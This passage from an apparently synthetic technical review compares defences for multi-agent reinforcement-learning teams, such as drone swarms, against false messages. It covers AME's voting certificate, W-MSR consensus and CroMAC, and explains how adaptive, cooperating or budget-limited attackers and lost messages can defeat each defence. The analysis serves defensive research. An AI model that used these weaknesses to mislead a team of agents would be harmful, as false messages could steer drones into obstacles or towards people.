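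This lowest return can be far below the average. Suppose two of the 28 pairs would lead an agent to make a serious mistake at each of ten critical timesteps. Without an attack, random selection would pick such a pair at all ten timesteps about once in 290 billion episodes. An attacker who controls two other senders could add 13 tainted votes to the two clean ones and cause all ten mistakes in every episode. Sun and colleagues suggest estimating the lowest return by running the policy during training, but no feasible number of runs would reveal such a rare outcome.

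The bound for continuous actions has a different form, because the median can be an action that no clean set proposed:

$$\min_\nu \tilde V_\nu(s) \geq V(s) - \frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma V_{max}\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ without an attack, $\tilde V_\nu(s)$ is the expected return with AME under attack $\nu$, and $V_{max}$ is the largest possible size of an expected return. Choosing a different action within the range of clean actions changes the immediate reward by at most $\epsilon_R$ and the probabilities of the next state by at most $\epsilon_P$, measured on a scale from 0 to 2.

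The bound is very loose in practice. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 0, every expected return lies between −100 and 0. If the choice of action never affects the immediate reward and changes the next state only once in 200 times, $\epsilon_P$ is 0.01 and the bound allows a loss of 99 points out of a possible 100. In a simulator where each acceleration leads to a different position with certainty, $\epsilon_P$ is 2 and the bound allows a loss of 19,800 points, so it excludes nothing. For continuous actions, AME's useful guarantee is therefore the one for single actions.

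### Experiments with up to three false senders

Sun and colleagues tested AME on three tasks, using $k = 2$ throughout. In FoodCollector, nine agents move around a plane with poisons and a large obstacle in the centre. Each agent has to find food of its own colour and loses half a point at every timestep until it has eaten all of it. It also loses a point whenever it touches poison. If an agent sees a teammate's food, it sends that teammate its own location and the relative distance to the food. An episode lasts 200 timesteps.

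InventoryManager has ten distributors that stock three products for 300 buyers. Each buyer picks a distributor at random, so a distributor sees about 30 requests per timestep. The distributors report these requests to one another to estimate overall demand, and they lose points when their stock doesn't match the requests they receive. In the image task, nine agents each see a 5 × 5 pixel patch of a handwritten digit. They move around the image for five timesteps, exchange learned messages and then classify the digit together.

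The simplest attackers filled their messages with random extreme values in FoodCollector and altered the true numbers in InventoryManager. For example, a distributor with requests for 18, 7 and 5 units could report them in random order, swap the highest and lowest, or mirror them around their average of 10 and report 2, 13 and 15.

The adaptive attackers were trained with reinforcement learning, using the negative of the victim's reward as their own. Sun and colleagues call them white-box because they know the victim's reward, but they learn by trial and error, much like Xue and colleagues' black-box attacker. Sun and colleagues also treat them as the worst case because the most harmful attack is in theory the solution to a reinforcement-learning problem, though an attacker may not find that solution in practice. The attackers in these tests also had to keep each number in a message within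 a set range, whereas the certificate allows numbers of any size.

With one or two false senders, AME's reward in FoodCollector and InventoryManager was similar to its reward without an attack, as the theory predicts. With three, the certificate no longer holds at $k = 2$, but AME still did better than both comparison teams, one with no defence and one trained against two learned attackers. Both teams' rewards fell sharply, and under strong adaptive attacks, the victims in these teams sometimes earned less than agents that had never communicated. AME also stayed robust in the image task, where the attacks misled both comparison teams.

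Sun and colleagues suggest that training against attackers failed here because there were too many agents, the policy couldn't know which messages were false, and the changes were too large to adapt to. The training method may also have contributed, since it alternated between one agent policy and one set of attackers, whereas MA3C, whose training worked well, kept a varied population. The failure shows that this form of training was inadequate, but it doesn't show that training can't work against large changes.

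Two further results show that counting clean sets doesn't fully explain AME's robustness. In the image task, AME remained accurate when six of the eight messages were random, even though only one of the 28 pairs was clean. Because the messages were random, the tainted pairs probably produced different wrong answers, which split their votes. In FoodCollector, AME also did much better than the undefended team when the agent used only one random pair at each timestep, with no vote, although with two false senders that pair is clean only 54% of the time. Learning to act on a few randomly chosen messages must therefore make a policy less dependent on any one sender, even without a vote.

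These results come from AME's designers, but both Ma and colleagues and *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* later used AME as a comparison in their own tests.

### The cost without an attack

An agent that acts on two messages at a time can't combine everything its teammates know. In InventoryManager, each run of the policy uses about 90 requests, its own 30 and those of two other distributors, instead of all 300. An estimate from 90 requests has about 1.8 times the random error of one from 300. Taking the median over 36 pairs recovers some of the lost accuracy. Sun and colleagues found that larger values of $k$ gave higher rewards when there was no attack but less protection against attacks. They recommend the largest $k$ for which the continuous certificate holds.

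Larger teams can use a larger $k$ but need far more computation. With 30 agents and three false messages, the largest permitted $k$ is 5, which gives 118,755 sets to evaluate at every timestep. The agent can instead sample some of the sets at random, but the guarantee then holds only with a certain probability. Sun and colleagues criticise an earlier method, designed for image classification, because the chance of such a guarantee holding at every timestep shrinks as the number of timesteps grows. Their own sampled version has the same problem. If the samples are independent, a guarantee that holds with 99% probability at each timestep has only a 13% chance of holding throughout a 200-step episode.

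Another proposal is to remove suspicious messages before the vote, so that $k$ can be larger. The agent computes the action that each message alone would lead to and compares it with the median of these actions. In a test with two compromised agents and six honest ones, the compromised agents' messages led to actions further from the median. In the team of 30, correctly removing one of three false messages would raise the permitted $k$ from 5 to 8. But if the agent removed an honest message by mistake and then used $k = 8$, only about 35% of the sets would contain no false messages, and the certificate would fail.

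### A certified action can still be wrong

In another example with 28 pairs and two false messages, a drone is heading towards an obstacle. Eight clean pairs propose turning left and seven propose turning right, since either would avoid the obstacle. The attacker makes all 13 tainted pairs propose flying straight on. If left is −1, straight is 0 and right is 1, the sorted list has eight values of −1, 13 of 0 and seven of 1. The median is 0, so the drone flies into the obstacle. The certificate still holds, because 0 lies between the clean proposals of −1 and 1.

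Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an action within the certified range can be unsafe. Their example is a car whose clean proposals are 40 and 50 miles per hour, where 45 is also safe. The certificate is useful for choices like this, where everything between two good actions is also good, but choosing which side of an obstacle to pass on is not such a choice.

AME takes the median of each component separately, so the certified range is a box rather than a line between proposals. If some clean pairs propose accelerating north and others east, the box includes accelerating fully in both directions at once and not accelerating at all.

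A majority vote avoids the problem of intermediate actions, but it doesn't ensure that the most popular honest choice wins. If 13 clean pairs propose left and two propose right, the attacker can add 13 votes for right, which then wins 15 to 13. The certificate still holds, though 13 of the 15 clean pairs proposed the other action. The clean pairs' most popular choice is certain to win only if all 15 agree, because 14 clean votes could tie with the remaining clean vote plus the attacker's 13. AME therefore protects a team best when its honest members would nearly all suggest the same action.

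### When only one teammate knows

Honest members can't all suggest the same action if only one of them has the relevant information. Suppose only one of the eight teammates, a scout, has seen the enemy. Its message appears in seven of the 28 pairs of messages. If the other 21 pairs agree on a different action, the scout loses the vote, even when no message is false.

No choice of $k$ can fix this for continuous actions. Each message appears in a share $k/(N-1)$ of all sets. This share must be above one half for the scout to decide the median alone, but below one half for the certificate to hold against one false message. The same conflict arises with larger groups of liars or informed teammates. With $k = 2$ and eight teammates, three liars taint 18 of the 28 pairs and break the certificate, and three is also the smallest number of informed teammates who can be sure of deciding the median.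 The vote can't treat honest and false minorities of the same size differently because it uses no other information that could distinguish them.

In a discrete vote, the scout's seven pairs can win if the other 21 split their votes among many actions. But seven votes are too few to certify the result against two false messages, and an attacker with 13 tainted pairs could easily outvote them.

The available results partly fit this account. Without an attack, AME won 38% of battles in the StarCraft task with a scout and ten banelings, while CroMAC, which combines messages without a vote, won 65%. AME's poor result in Gold Panner also fits. But in a foraging task where only one of three agents could see the map, AME succeeded 77% of the time and CroMAC 71%. This test is weaker evidence about voting because each agent received only two messages. With $k = 1$, half of the sets consist of the informed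 agent's message, and with $k = 2$, AME is an ordinary policy without a vote.

### When honest agents pass on a lie

The certificate holds only for a limited number of false messages, which can differ from the number of lying agents. In FoodCollector, messages contain only what the sender has seen, so one liar can falsify only its own messages. In versions of CommNet with a second round of messages, one liar can alter every message that honest agents send in that round, which leaves the victim with no pair of unaltered messages.

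The same can happen over time when agents have memory. In the image task, the network that produces an agent's messages takes in the average of the messages it received earlier, so false content can spread to later messages from honest agents. AME still did well there, but counting the compromised senders would not prove that enough messages were clean. To make the certificate apply, a designer could require senders to report only their own observations, though this rules out many learned protocols.

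Relaying can also make a team more robust if agents pass on the original values unchanged. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) found that a team needs fewer direct links to tolerate false values when agents also receive values from beyond their direct neighbours. A relayed original gives the receiver another report to compare with the rest, whereas a learned summary mixes false information with honest information.

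### An older rule that discards extremes

Control engineers had a proven defence against lying minorities before AME. According to *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus in Adversarial Environment* (2020), LeBlanc and colleagues developed the Weighted Mean-Subsequence-Reduced algorithm (W-MSR) from an earlier method. It helps a network of agents agree on a number, such as a meeting point along a line, and involves no learning. At each step, an agent does the following:

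1. It collects its neighbours' current values and compares them with its own.
2. It discards the $F$ largest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$.
3. It does the same with the smallest values below its own.
4. It moves to a weighted average of its own value and the ones that remain.

Suppose a drone at 12 m receives reports of 8, 9, 10, 11, 13, 14, 810 and 810 m, and $F$ is 2. It discards 8, 9 and both reports of 810. It then averages the remaining four reports and its own 12 with equal weights, and stays at 12 m. If at most $F$ neighbours send false values, any false value that survives must fall between honest ones, for much the same reason that AME's median can't leave the clean range.

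W-MSR's guarantee covers the whole network, whereas AME's certificate applies to one receiver at one timestep. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives a sufficient condition for all honest agents to converge to one value within the range of their starting values: each agent has at most $F$ malicious neighbours, and the network is $(2F+1)$-robust. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with $r$ or more neighbours outside that group. The honest agents don't need to identify the malicious ones or know the layout of the network.

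In a fully connected team of nine, the smaller of any two non-overlapping groups has at most four members, each with at least five neighbours outside the group. The team is therefore 5-robust and can tolerate $F = 2$. Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022), in *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, checked the algorithm's proof with a computer, so an error in the mathematics is unlikely, but this does not show that a real network meets the proof's conditions.

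*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) notes that a highly connected network can fail to agree under W-MSR even without a liar. Suppose five drones are at 0 m and five are at 10 m, and each has links to everyone in its own group and to one drone in the other. With $F = 1$, every drone discards the only report from the other group as extreme, so the groups stay 10 m apart. The drones in Mahran and colleagues' formation have a similar problem because each receives information from just two neighbours. A drone positioned between its neighbours would discard both reports and stay where it is.

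Testing a large network for robustness also takes too much computation to be practical, according to *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022). Moving drones gain and lose links, so a team that satisfies the condition at take-off may not satisfy it a minute later. *Resilient Networking in Formation Flying UAVs* (2020) applies W-MSR to the positions of drones in formation and also requires $(2F+1)$-robustness.

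Like AME, W-MSR has difficulty with single scouts and intermediate values. If a lone leader knows a destination outside the range of the team's current values, its followers discard that value as extreme. *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values* (2018) shows which networks can follow leaders to such a destination. Honest drones that start on both sides of an obstacle may also agree to meet inside it. The larger difference between the two methods is that W-MSR needs values with a shared meaning, so it can protect a reported position but not a learned message.

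### Small changes to every message

AME and W-MSR can't help if the attacker alters every message. *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (Yuan, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this case with CroMAC, which assumes that the attacker can alter every message but can change each number in it by at most a small amount $\epsilon$.

CroMAC treats each message as a partial view of the same state. A network turns message $j$ into an estimate $\mu_j$ with a variance $\sigma_j^2$, and the receiver combines the estimates:

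$$\mu = \frac{\sum_j \mu_j / \sigma_j^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$$

The more precise an estimate appears, the more it counts. If seven messages each lead to an estimate of 10 with a variance of 1, and an eighth leads to an estimate of 20 with a variance of 0.01, the combined estimate is 19.3. An informed scout can therefore outweigh seven uninformed teammates. A liar who was free to replace a whole message could do the same, which is why CroMAC relies on the limit $\epsilon$.

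To train a policy that small changes can't mislead, Yuan and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which calculates how far a network's output can move when its input moves by a given amount. For the simple function $2x_1 - 3x_2$, a change of up to 0.1 in each input can move the output by up to 0.5. Applied to the network that estimates action values, this gives a lower bound $\underline{Q}$ and an upper bound $\overline{Q}$ for each action. Training then reduces

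$$\sum_y \max\left(0,\ Q(a) - Q(y)\right) \cdot \max\left(0,\ \overline{Q}(y) - \underline{Q}(a)\right)$$

where $a$ is the chosen action and $y$ runs over all actions. The second factor is positive when the bounds overlap, meaning that a permitted change might make $y$ look better than $a$. The first factor gives more weight to overlaps where the mistake would be costly. If the chosen action's value lies between 4.5 and 5.5 and no other action can exceed 4.4, no permitted change can alter the choice.

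This is not a full proof for the deployed team, for two reasons. First, the bounds apply to an encoding of the true state, which is available only in training. Deployed agents instead use an estimate that combines the messages. They have learned to keep it close to that encoding, but nothing limits the remaining difference. Second, the calculation assumes a limit on how far changed messages can move the combined estimate. CroMAC sets this limit to $\kappa\epsilon$, where $\kappa$ is a constant chosen by experiment. But the derivation behind this choice contains a term that depends on how much the messages differ from one another and doesn't shrink with $\epsilon$, so no fixed multiple of $\epsilon$ is sure to cover it.

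In practice, CroMAC withstood small changes to messages well. The table gives success rates without an attack and under a gradient attack on all messages, with the same $\epsilon$ as in CroMAC's training.

| Task | CroMAC, no attack | AME, no attack | CroMAC, attacked | AME, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, three corridors | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Foraging, one agent sees the map | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
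| Traffic Junction, slow | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| StarCraft, scout and ten banelings | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

CroMAC did better than AME under attack in all four tasks, but the attack clearly reduced AME's success rate only in Hallway and the foraging task. In the other two, AME did badly even without the attack. Results varied a lot between training runs, and CroMAC's higher score in Traffic Junction under attack is probably due to chance. At the largest $\epsilon$ tested, CroMAC's success rate in Hallway fell to 0.66 and AME's to 0.10, but in StarCraft AME did better, with 0.43 to CroMAC's 0.34.

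The comparison favors CroMAC because the attacks alter every message, which violates AME's assumption that fewer than half are false. The gradient attacks also change each number in a message only slightly, for example by at most 0.0005 in Traffic Junction and 0.0075 in the StarCraft task. They therefore don't test how well CroMAC works when one sender replaces its whole message, which is the case AME was designed for.

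| | AME | W-MSR | CroMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may change | Fewer than half of the messages, by any amount | Values from up to $F$ neighbours of each agent, by any amount | Every message, but each number by at most $\epsilon$ |
| What else must hold | A small enough $k$ and, for discrete actions, enough votes | A sufficiently robust network | A large enough $\kappa$ and an accurate estimate of the state |
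| What follows | An action within the range of clean proposals | Agreement within the range of honest starting values | An unchanged choice of action, approximately |
| A lone scout | Usually loses the vote | Neighbours discard its value | Can prevail if its message seems precise |

The assumption behind AME and W-MSR is more realistic for a drone team that authenticates its messages, because the main remaining threat is a few captured drones that can send anything. CroMAC's assumption better describes noisy sensors, or a cautious attacker who has infected the whole team's software and wants to avoid detection. An attacker who replaced one message and slightly altered all the others would violate the assumptions of all three methods.

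## Do the defences work against attacks they were not tested on?

Most of the defences still helped against an attack that was not used to build them. There is less evidence about attackers that adapt to a defence, and very little about attackers that cooperate or about teams that also lose messages. Older defences often did far worse than in their original papers when the designers of newer defences reran them. Those designers had little reason to make a competing defence perform well, but theory predicts some of the weaknesses they found.

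### The tests side by side

The table shows what each defence's designers tested. Herm is the method from Song and colleagues that gives more weight to surprising observations. It builds messages from long random vectors, one for each object, property and value. These vectors are nearly always very different, so noise rarely turns one into another.

| Defence | Built against | Other attacks in the tests | Did the attacker adapt? | False senders or messages | Team size | Tasks (simulated unless stated) |
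|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message filter | One learned attacker | The same attacker, retrained | Yes | 1 or 2 senders | 3 to 20 | Predator-Prey, Traffic Junction, StarCraft |
| R-MACRL | A growing set of learned attackers | Not reported | Only during training | 1 or 2 senders | 3 to 20 | Predator-Prey, Traffic Junction, StarCraft |
| MA3C | 20 varied attackers | New trained attackers, random noise, larger changes | Unclear | All senders, limited changes | Up to 11 | Hallway, StarCraft, Gold Panner, Traffic Junction |
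| DMAC | Blocked links | Learned attack, random messages | Unclear | Not reported | 7 to 10 | StarCraft, navigation, Traffic Junction, Predator-Prey |
| Confidence weights | No attacks, only honest data | Faulty, naive, cautious and omniscient liars | Yes | 1 or 2 senders | 6 or 8 | Image classification, coverage |
| ADMAC | Random messages, one gradient attack | Four others | Not reported | Each message with a fixed probability | 5 | Food Collector, Predator-Prey, Treasure Hunt |
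| Formation filter | No attacks, only honest data | Repeated, shifted and noisy reports | No | 10% to 30% of messages | 3 | Formation flight |
| AME | Any content in fewer than half of the messages | Random and altered messages, learned attackers | Yes | 1 to 3 senders, up to 6 with random messages | 9 or 10 | FoodCollector, InventoryManager, image classification |
| CroMAC | Small changes to every message | Larger changes | Gradient attacks only | All senders | Up to 11 | Hallway, foraging, Traffic Junction, StarCraft |
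| Herm | Channel noise | Gradient attacks | Gradient attacks only | All senders | Not reported | Hallway, foraging, StarCraft |
| Spatial fingerprints | Invented teammates | Moving attackers, varying power | Only its power | 1 robot posing as several | Up to 10 | Real wheeled robots and quadrotors |

The scores in these papers can't be used to rank the defences, because the same number of liars can be a mild attack or a severe one. One liar supplies half of the messages that each honest agent receives in a team of three, but only an eighth in a team of nine. AME's guarantee covers the team of nine but not the team of three.

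Spatial fingerprints are the only defence in the table that researchers tested on physical robots. They check where a signal comes from, not whether its content is true. The defences that judge or combine message content ran only in simulation.

### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters a defence

Let $R(d,a)$ be a team's average return with defence $d$ under attack $a$. A test with a fixed set of attacks $T$ measures the lowest return over that set, whereas the worst case covers the set $A$ of all attacks within the budget:

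$$\min_{a \in A} R(d,a) \;\leq\; \min_{a \in T} R(d,a)$$

A fixed test can therefore overstate the worst-case return, but it can understate it only by chance. Designers widen the gap when they try several versions of a defence and keep the one that does best on $T$, since that version may suit those particular attacks.

In the large Traffic Junction, Standen and colleagues' attack hardly affected an undefended team when the attack used the usual loss, but did severe damage when it used the maximum loss. A researcher who tested only the usual loss could have given this team a defence that did nothing and reported that it worked.

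Researchers also have few attacks to test defences against. Standen and colleagues, who had earlier surveyed attacks on multi-agent learning, call altering messages between agents a nascent topic and cite only four earlier attacks of this kind, one of them against a system without reinforcement learning. They say that in three of the four, the attacker chose which messages to alter without considering the effect, and that the fourth targeted teams so small that there was only one message to alter.

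An attack known to be strong can still be weak in a particular test. Song and colleagues used two gradient attacks, one that changes a message in a single step and one that takes five smaller steps. The five-step attack can adjust its direction between steps, so it should do at least about as much damage if both attacks can change the message by the same total amount. But at the same scale setting, it did less damage in all 20 comparisons where the two results differed. In one version of Hallway, for instance, CroMAC succeeded 6.0% of the time under the one-step attack and 39.5% under the five-step attack.

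The formulas suggest that this is because the five-step attack also had to keep the total change within a fixed distance of the original message. If that distance equals the typical message size used to scale both attacks, the one-step attack at a setting of 0.3 could move a message of 128 numbers more than three times as far as the five-step attack could. The five-step results therefore show how the defences cope with a more restricted attacker rather than a stronger one.

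In research on image classifiers, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though the designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. None of the papers in the table is an outside audit of this kind. At most, the designer of a competing defence reran an earlier one, usually against general-purpose attacks.

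An adaptive test fixes the defence first and only then looks for an attack. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* provides a usable procedure, although its attacker misled the team through actions instead of messages:

1. The researchers choose the final version of the defended team by its results against the attacker from training.
2. They freeze everything, including the network with which agents estimate who is hostile.
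3. They train a new attacker against the frozen team. It may use the full state of the environment and the reward while it learns.
4. They test that attacker with only its own local observations.

A weak defence would pass even an adaptive test if the attacker were badly trained. Yuan and colleagues trained two attackers in different ways against the same kind of team, with at most 500,000 training samples. One used a single network to alter every link, and the other used one cooperating part for each sender. Both did much more damage than random noise, and the second did more than the first. An adaptive test is therefore more convincing if it uses several kinds of attacker.

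### New ways of calculating a false message

The most convincing evidence comes from defences that used no false messages in training, because any false message is new to them. One such defence, DMAC, raised the success rate in Ma and colleagues' experiments by 31 percentage points under the learned attack and by 35 under random messages, averaged over both communication methods and all four tasks. The model behind Mitchell and colleagues' confidence weights also learned only from honest data, and the weights still kept a naive liar from doing much harm.

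ADMAC was tested against more attacks, but they are less varied, because three of its four new attacks aim only to change the victim's action, as Standen and colleagues' usual loss does. Agents in Food Collector can move in eight directions, so an attack can succeed by this measure if it sends an agent in a neighbouring direction, which may barely reduce the team's reward.

*Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* partly addresses this with a second set of tests, in which the attacker tries to change the victim's whole distribution over actions. ADMAC did well again. But neither objective is designed to find the action that would hurt the team most, so an attacker using an objective such as maximum loss could still do more damage.

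### Attackers that respond to the defence

For most of the defences in the table, it isn't clear whether an attacker was trained against the finished version. Where one was, the results varied widely. The single filter lost much of its protection, the omniscient liar removed about half of the advantage that Mitchell and colleagues' image team got from communicating, and AME lost little with one or two false senders. AME has the strongest case of the three because its certificate for single actions doesn't depend on how well the attacker was trained.

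It is unclear whether DMAC was tested against an attacker trained to beat the defended team. Ma and colleagues call their learned attack adaptive, but they report DMAC's 60.4% win rate in StarCraft against "the same attack" that had beaten the undefended team. This could mean the same training procedure or the same trained attacker. If it was the same attacker, retraining may have helped only because the team now responded to messages differently, so lies designed for the old policy no longer worked. A new attacker could then learn lies that work against the new policy.

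The results with random messages count against this explanation. Random messages aren't designed for any policy, so a team can't avoid their effects by changing how it responds to particular lies, yet DMAC helped at least as much against them. Its gain is probably real, but it is unknown how much would remain after the attacker retrained.

Yuan and colleagues trained new attackers for their main test of MA3C, but they don't say clearly whether they trained a separate set against each defended team.

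### More liars, and liars that cooperate

When two agents in Xue and colleagues' four-agent StarCraft teams are compromised, two of the three messages each honest agent receives are false, so a majority vote could not work. The filter could still restore coordination because it examines each message separately.

R-MACRL's advantage over the single filter was again small. It scored 15.86 to the filter's 15.50 in the task with four banelings, and 18.39 to 17.03 in the task where a scout directs three fighters. The confidence intervals overlap slightly in the first task and are separated by a small gap in the second.

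The two attackers in these tests did not cooperate, but an enemy who has captured two drones could plan in advance for both to report the same invented target. The drones would not need to exchange messages during the attack. This attack would be especially hard for confidence weights to counter, because they rely on agreement between senders and the two false reports would agree.

Attackers can do much more harm by cooperating, as three did in the shared-perception study of vehicles when they optimised their messages together. MA3C provides the best experimental evidence of a defence against cooperation, because the parts of each attacker learn together from a single reward, but the budget limits how much they can change each message. If attackers can send anything, AME's certificate is the stronger evidence. Its proof assumes that one opponent controls every set of messages that contains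 a false one, so cooperation gives attackers no extra power as long as there are few enough of them.

### New tasks, team sizes and message schemes

Several of these methods work with more than one way of communicating. Yuan and colleagues applied MA3C to teams that share their observations, and also to NDQ in StarCraft and TarMAC in Traffic Junction, where it again did better than the simpler kinds of training. Xue and colleagues used their filter with three message schemes, and Ma and colleagues used DMAC with two.

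In each case, however, the researchers retrained the defence for the new scheme or task. This shows that the training procedure is general, but not whether a trained defence would keep working if the team or its task changed. An army would need to know that before adding drones to a swarm or sending it on a different mission.

The closest thing to a direct test exposed MA3C to larger attacks than it had faced in training. It still outperformed the other methods, but it needed further training to cope with much larger attacks, where the limit on changes rose from 1 to 5 in Hallway and from 2 to 15 in Gold Panner.

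Some defences should transfer to a different team size more easily than others. Xue and colleagues' filter reads one message at a time, and ADMAC's estimator reads one message together with the receiver's own information, so either could handle extra teammates without a change to its network. AME's voting rule also works for any team size, but its policy was trained to act on exactly $k$ messages, and a different team may need a different $k$. Mitchell and colleagues' method needs a new assumption about the number of liars if a larger team is likely to contain more of them. None of these defences would transfer easily to a different message scheme, because there is no reason to expect a filter trained on one learned code to work on another.

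### What happened when competitors reran a defence

Ma and colleagues reran both R-MACRL and AME. The table shows how often their T2MAC teams completed each task under the learned attack.

| Task | Undefended, no attack | Undefended | R-MACRL | AME | DMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 81.2% | 27.8% | 33.2% | 37.6% | 60.4% |
| Navigation | 87.4% | 30.1% | 39.8% | 42.4% | 62.7% |
| Traffic Junction | 91.7% | 45.8% | 47.4% | 50.8% | 70.4% |
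| Predator-Prey | 88.6% | 37.9% | 38.2% | 40.5% | 66.3% |

When the tests with I2C are included, R-MACRL recovered about 9% of the loss caused by the attack, AME 16% and DMAC 60%. In Xue and colleagues' original Traffic Junction tests, even the single filter recovered about 73% of the loss, but in Ma and colleagues' version, R-MACRL recovered only 3% with T2MAC and 5% with I2C.

The set-up may explain part of this difference. In the original tests, the filter faced the attacker it had trained on, but Ma and colleagues don't state in their main text which attackers they used to train R-MACRL. They also don't give the number of false senders, so AME may have faced more than its guarantee allows.

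AME also has few messages to vote on when agents use T2MAC. Ma and colleagues report an average communication frequency of 28.6 per link in StarCraft. If this is the percentage of timesteps in which a link is active, an agent with eight teammates receives messages from about 2.3 of them at a time, and one teammate sending false messages can easily supply half of what it receives. DMAC left this average almost unchanged, at 28.4, but reduced the standard deviation between links from 14.0 to 9.0.

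Song and colleagues reran CroMAC and added AME to MAIC, an existing communication method. The table gives success rates without an attack and under the mildest one-step gradient attack, which changes each number in a message by about a tenth of the typical largest value.

| Task | CroMAC, no attack | CroMAC, attacked | MAIC with AME, no attack | MAIC with AME, attacked | Herm, no attack | Herm, attacked |
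|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 5m_large | 16.3% | 10.7% | 48.9% | 44.1% | 67.2% | 58.3% |
| StarCraft, 5z_vs_1ul | 64.5% | 10.5% | 77.8% | 60.8% | 79.0% | 68.5% |
| Hallway 4 | 99.3% | 16.2% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Hallway 5 | 98.1% | 96.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 100% | 98.0% |

CroMAC lost nearly all of its success in one version of Hallway and almost none in the other. In its original evaluation, it reportedly lost only a little in Hallway under the attack it was built for. The changes in the new test were probably larger than the ones CroMAC had trained for, so the new result doesn't contradict the original claim.

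The spreads between runs in this table can't all be right. Some averages of 0.0% are listed with spreads of up to 0.9 percentage points, but no run can score below zero, so runs whose average rounds to 0.0% can barely vary. The averages may still be correct, but the spreads can't be used to judge small differences.

AME is the defence that competitors have rerun most often, and their results without an attack differ sharply. In Ma and colleagues' tests, adding AME slightly raised the success rate in all eight cases. In the ADMAC paper's tests, AME did badly without an attack. AME had a success rate of 98% in the three-corridor Hallway in the CroMAC paper, but no more than about 5% in Song and colleagues' versions of Hallway. Song and colleagues' table has no result for MAIC without AME, so the low score may partly reflect MAIC's own difficulty with Hallway. Differences this large suggest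 that the papers tested quite different implementations of AME.

The ADMAC comparison also often tested AME under conditions its guarantee does not cover. Each of the five agents received four messages, so the guarantee held only if no more than one was false. If the attacker altered each message with a probability of 0.3, a rate the paper uses, an agent would receive two or more false messages in about 35% of timesteps.

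Researchers presenting a competing defence ran all these comparisons, and they had much more reason to tune their own method carefully than to tune the others. CroMAC and MA3C also share several authors, so their tests of AME don't count as two independent checks. Competitors' descriptions of each other's methods need caution too. Xue and colleagues describe Mitchell and colleagues' method as a defence against random attacks, although Mitchell and colleagues also tested it against liars that had learned to deceive.

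The most credible criticism of AME is that it does poorly on tasks where a particular message is essential. Yuan and colleagues, Song and colleagues, and ADMAC's designers all attribute its poor results to such tasks, and the weakness follows from how AME's vote works. They give no common estimate of how large the problem is. There is even less independent evidence for MA3C, DMAC and ADMAC, since none of them is a baseline in these comparisons.

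### False messages on a bad radio link

Real drones lose some messages and receive others late or with errors, whether or not anyone is sending them false ones. Most researchers study these problems separately from deception. In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026) tested their method, MARC, with lossy channels and very little bandwidth. They designed it to make messages informative and robust to physical limits, not to protect receivers from false messages. Yuan and colleagues (MA3C) and Song and colleagues (Herm) tested their methods against noise and against attacks, but reported the two conditions separately.

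Xue and colleagues came closest to a combined test. They chose CommNet to represent communication with delay, in which a message takes one or more timesteps to arrive, and added a lying agent. But the agents had trained with this delay, so the test doesn't show what happens when messages arrive unpredictably late.

Lost messages can remove a guarantee even when the number of captured drones stays the same. Suppose a team of nine drones uses AME with $k = 2$ and continuous actions, and two captured drones send false messages that always arrive. If all six honest messages also arrive, 15 of the 28 pairs are clean and the certificate holds. If one honest message is lost, only 10 of 21 pairs are clean and the certificate fails. If each honest message has a 10% chance of being lost, the certificate fails in 47% of timesteps.

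With only one captured drone, the certificate still holds after the loss of any three honest messages, and it fails in about 0.3% of timesteps. The team with two captured drones could use $k = 1$, which would reduce failures to about one timestep in 800, but each run of the policy would then use only one message. A designer who expects lost messages therefore has to choose a smaller $k$ than the number of liars alone would require, which lowers performance when nobody is lying.

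Delay can also make an honest report look false. Mitchell and colleagues' method compares messages from the same moment, so a moving drone's old report may contradict its neighbours' reports. Rudzītis and Chiumento's formation filter learned from flights with reliable communication, and one of the faults it looks for is a repeated old report. If a drone's software fills gaps by repeating the last report it received, the filter could treat an honest sender on a poor link as faulty. A timestamp would show that a message is old, but the receiver would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

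### What false alarms cost

Ma and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how a filter affects performance when there is no attack. R-MACRL lowered the success rate in six of their eight cases without an attack, by up to 2.5 percentage points, and raised it slightly in the other two. On average, the success rate fell by about half a percentage point. They do not report the spread between runs, so some of these small differences may be due to chance.

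Whether this cost is worth paying depends on how often the team comes under attack. Suppose a filter adds $g$ points to the success rate in episodes with an attack and costs $c$ points in the others. It raises the overall success rate only if the share of episodes with an attack, $q$, satisfies

$$q > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

In Ma and colleagues' tests, R-MACRL gained 4.5 points on average under the learned attack and lost 0.5 without one, so it would improve the average result if more than about one episode in ten involved an attack. In the navigation task with T2MAC, where it gained 9.7 points and lost 2.5, the threshold is about one in five. These thresholds treat all failures as equally serious. If failures under attack are much worse, for example because the enemy can steer the drones towards people, a filter could be worthwhile at a much lower rate of attack.

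A filter that worked as well as DMAC did in these tests would have a far lower threshold. DMAC itself has no threshold on these figures, because its teams also did better than the undefended ones when there was no attack. This may be partly because Ma and colleagues retrained the DMAC teams. On a noisy or delayed link, more honest messages would look abnormal, so $c$ would probably be higher for any filter that has learned what normal messages look like.
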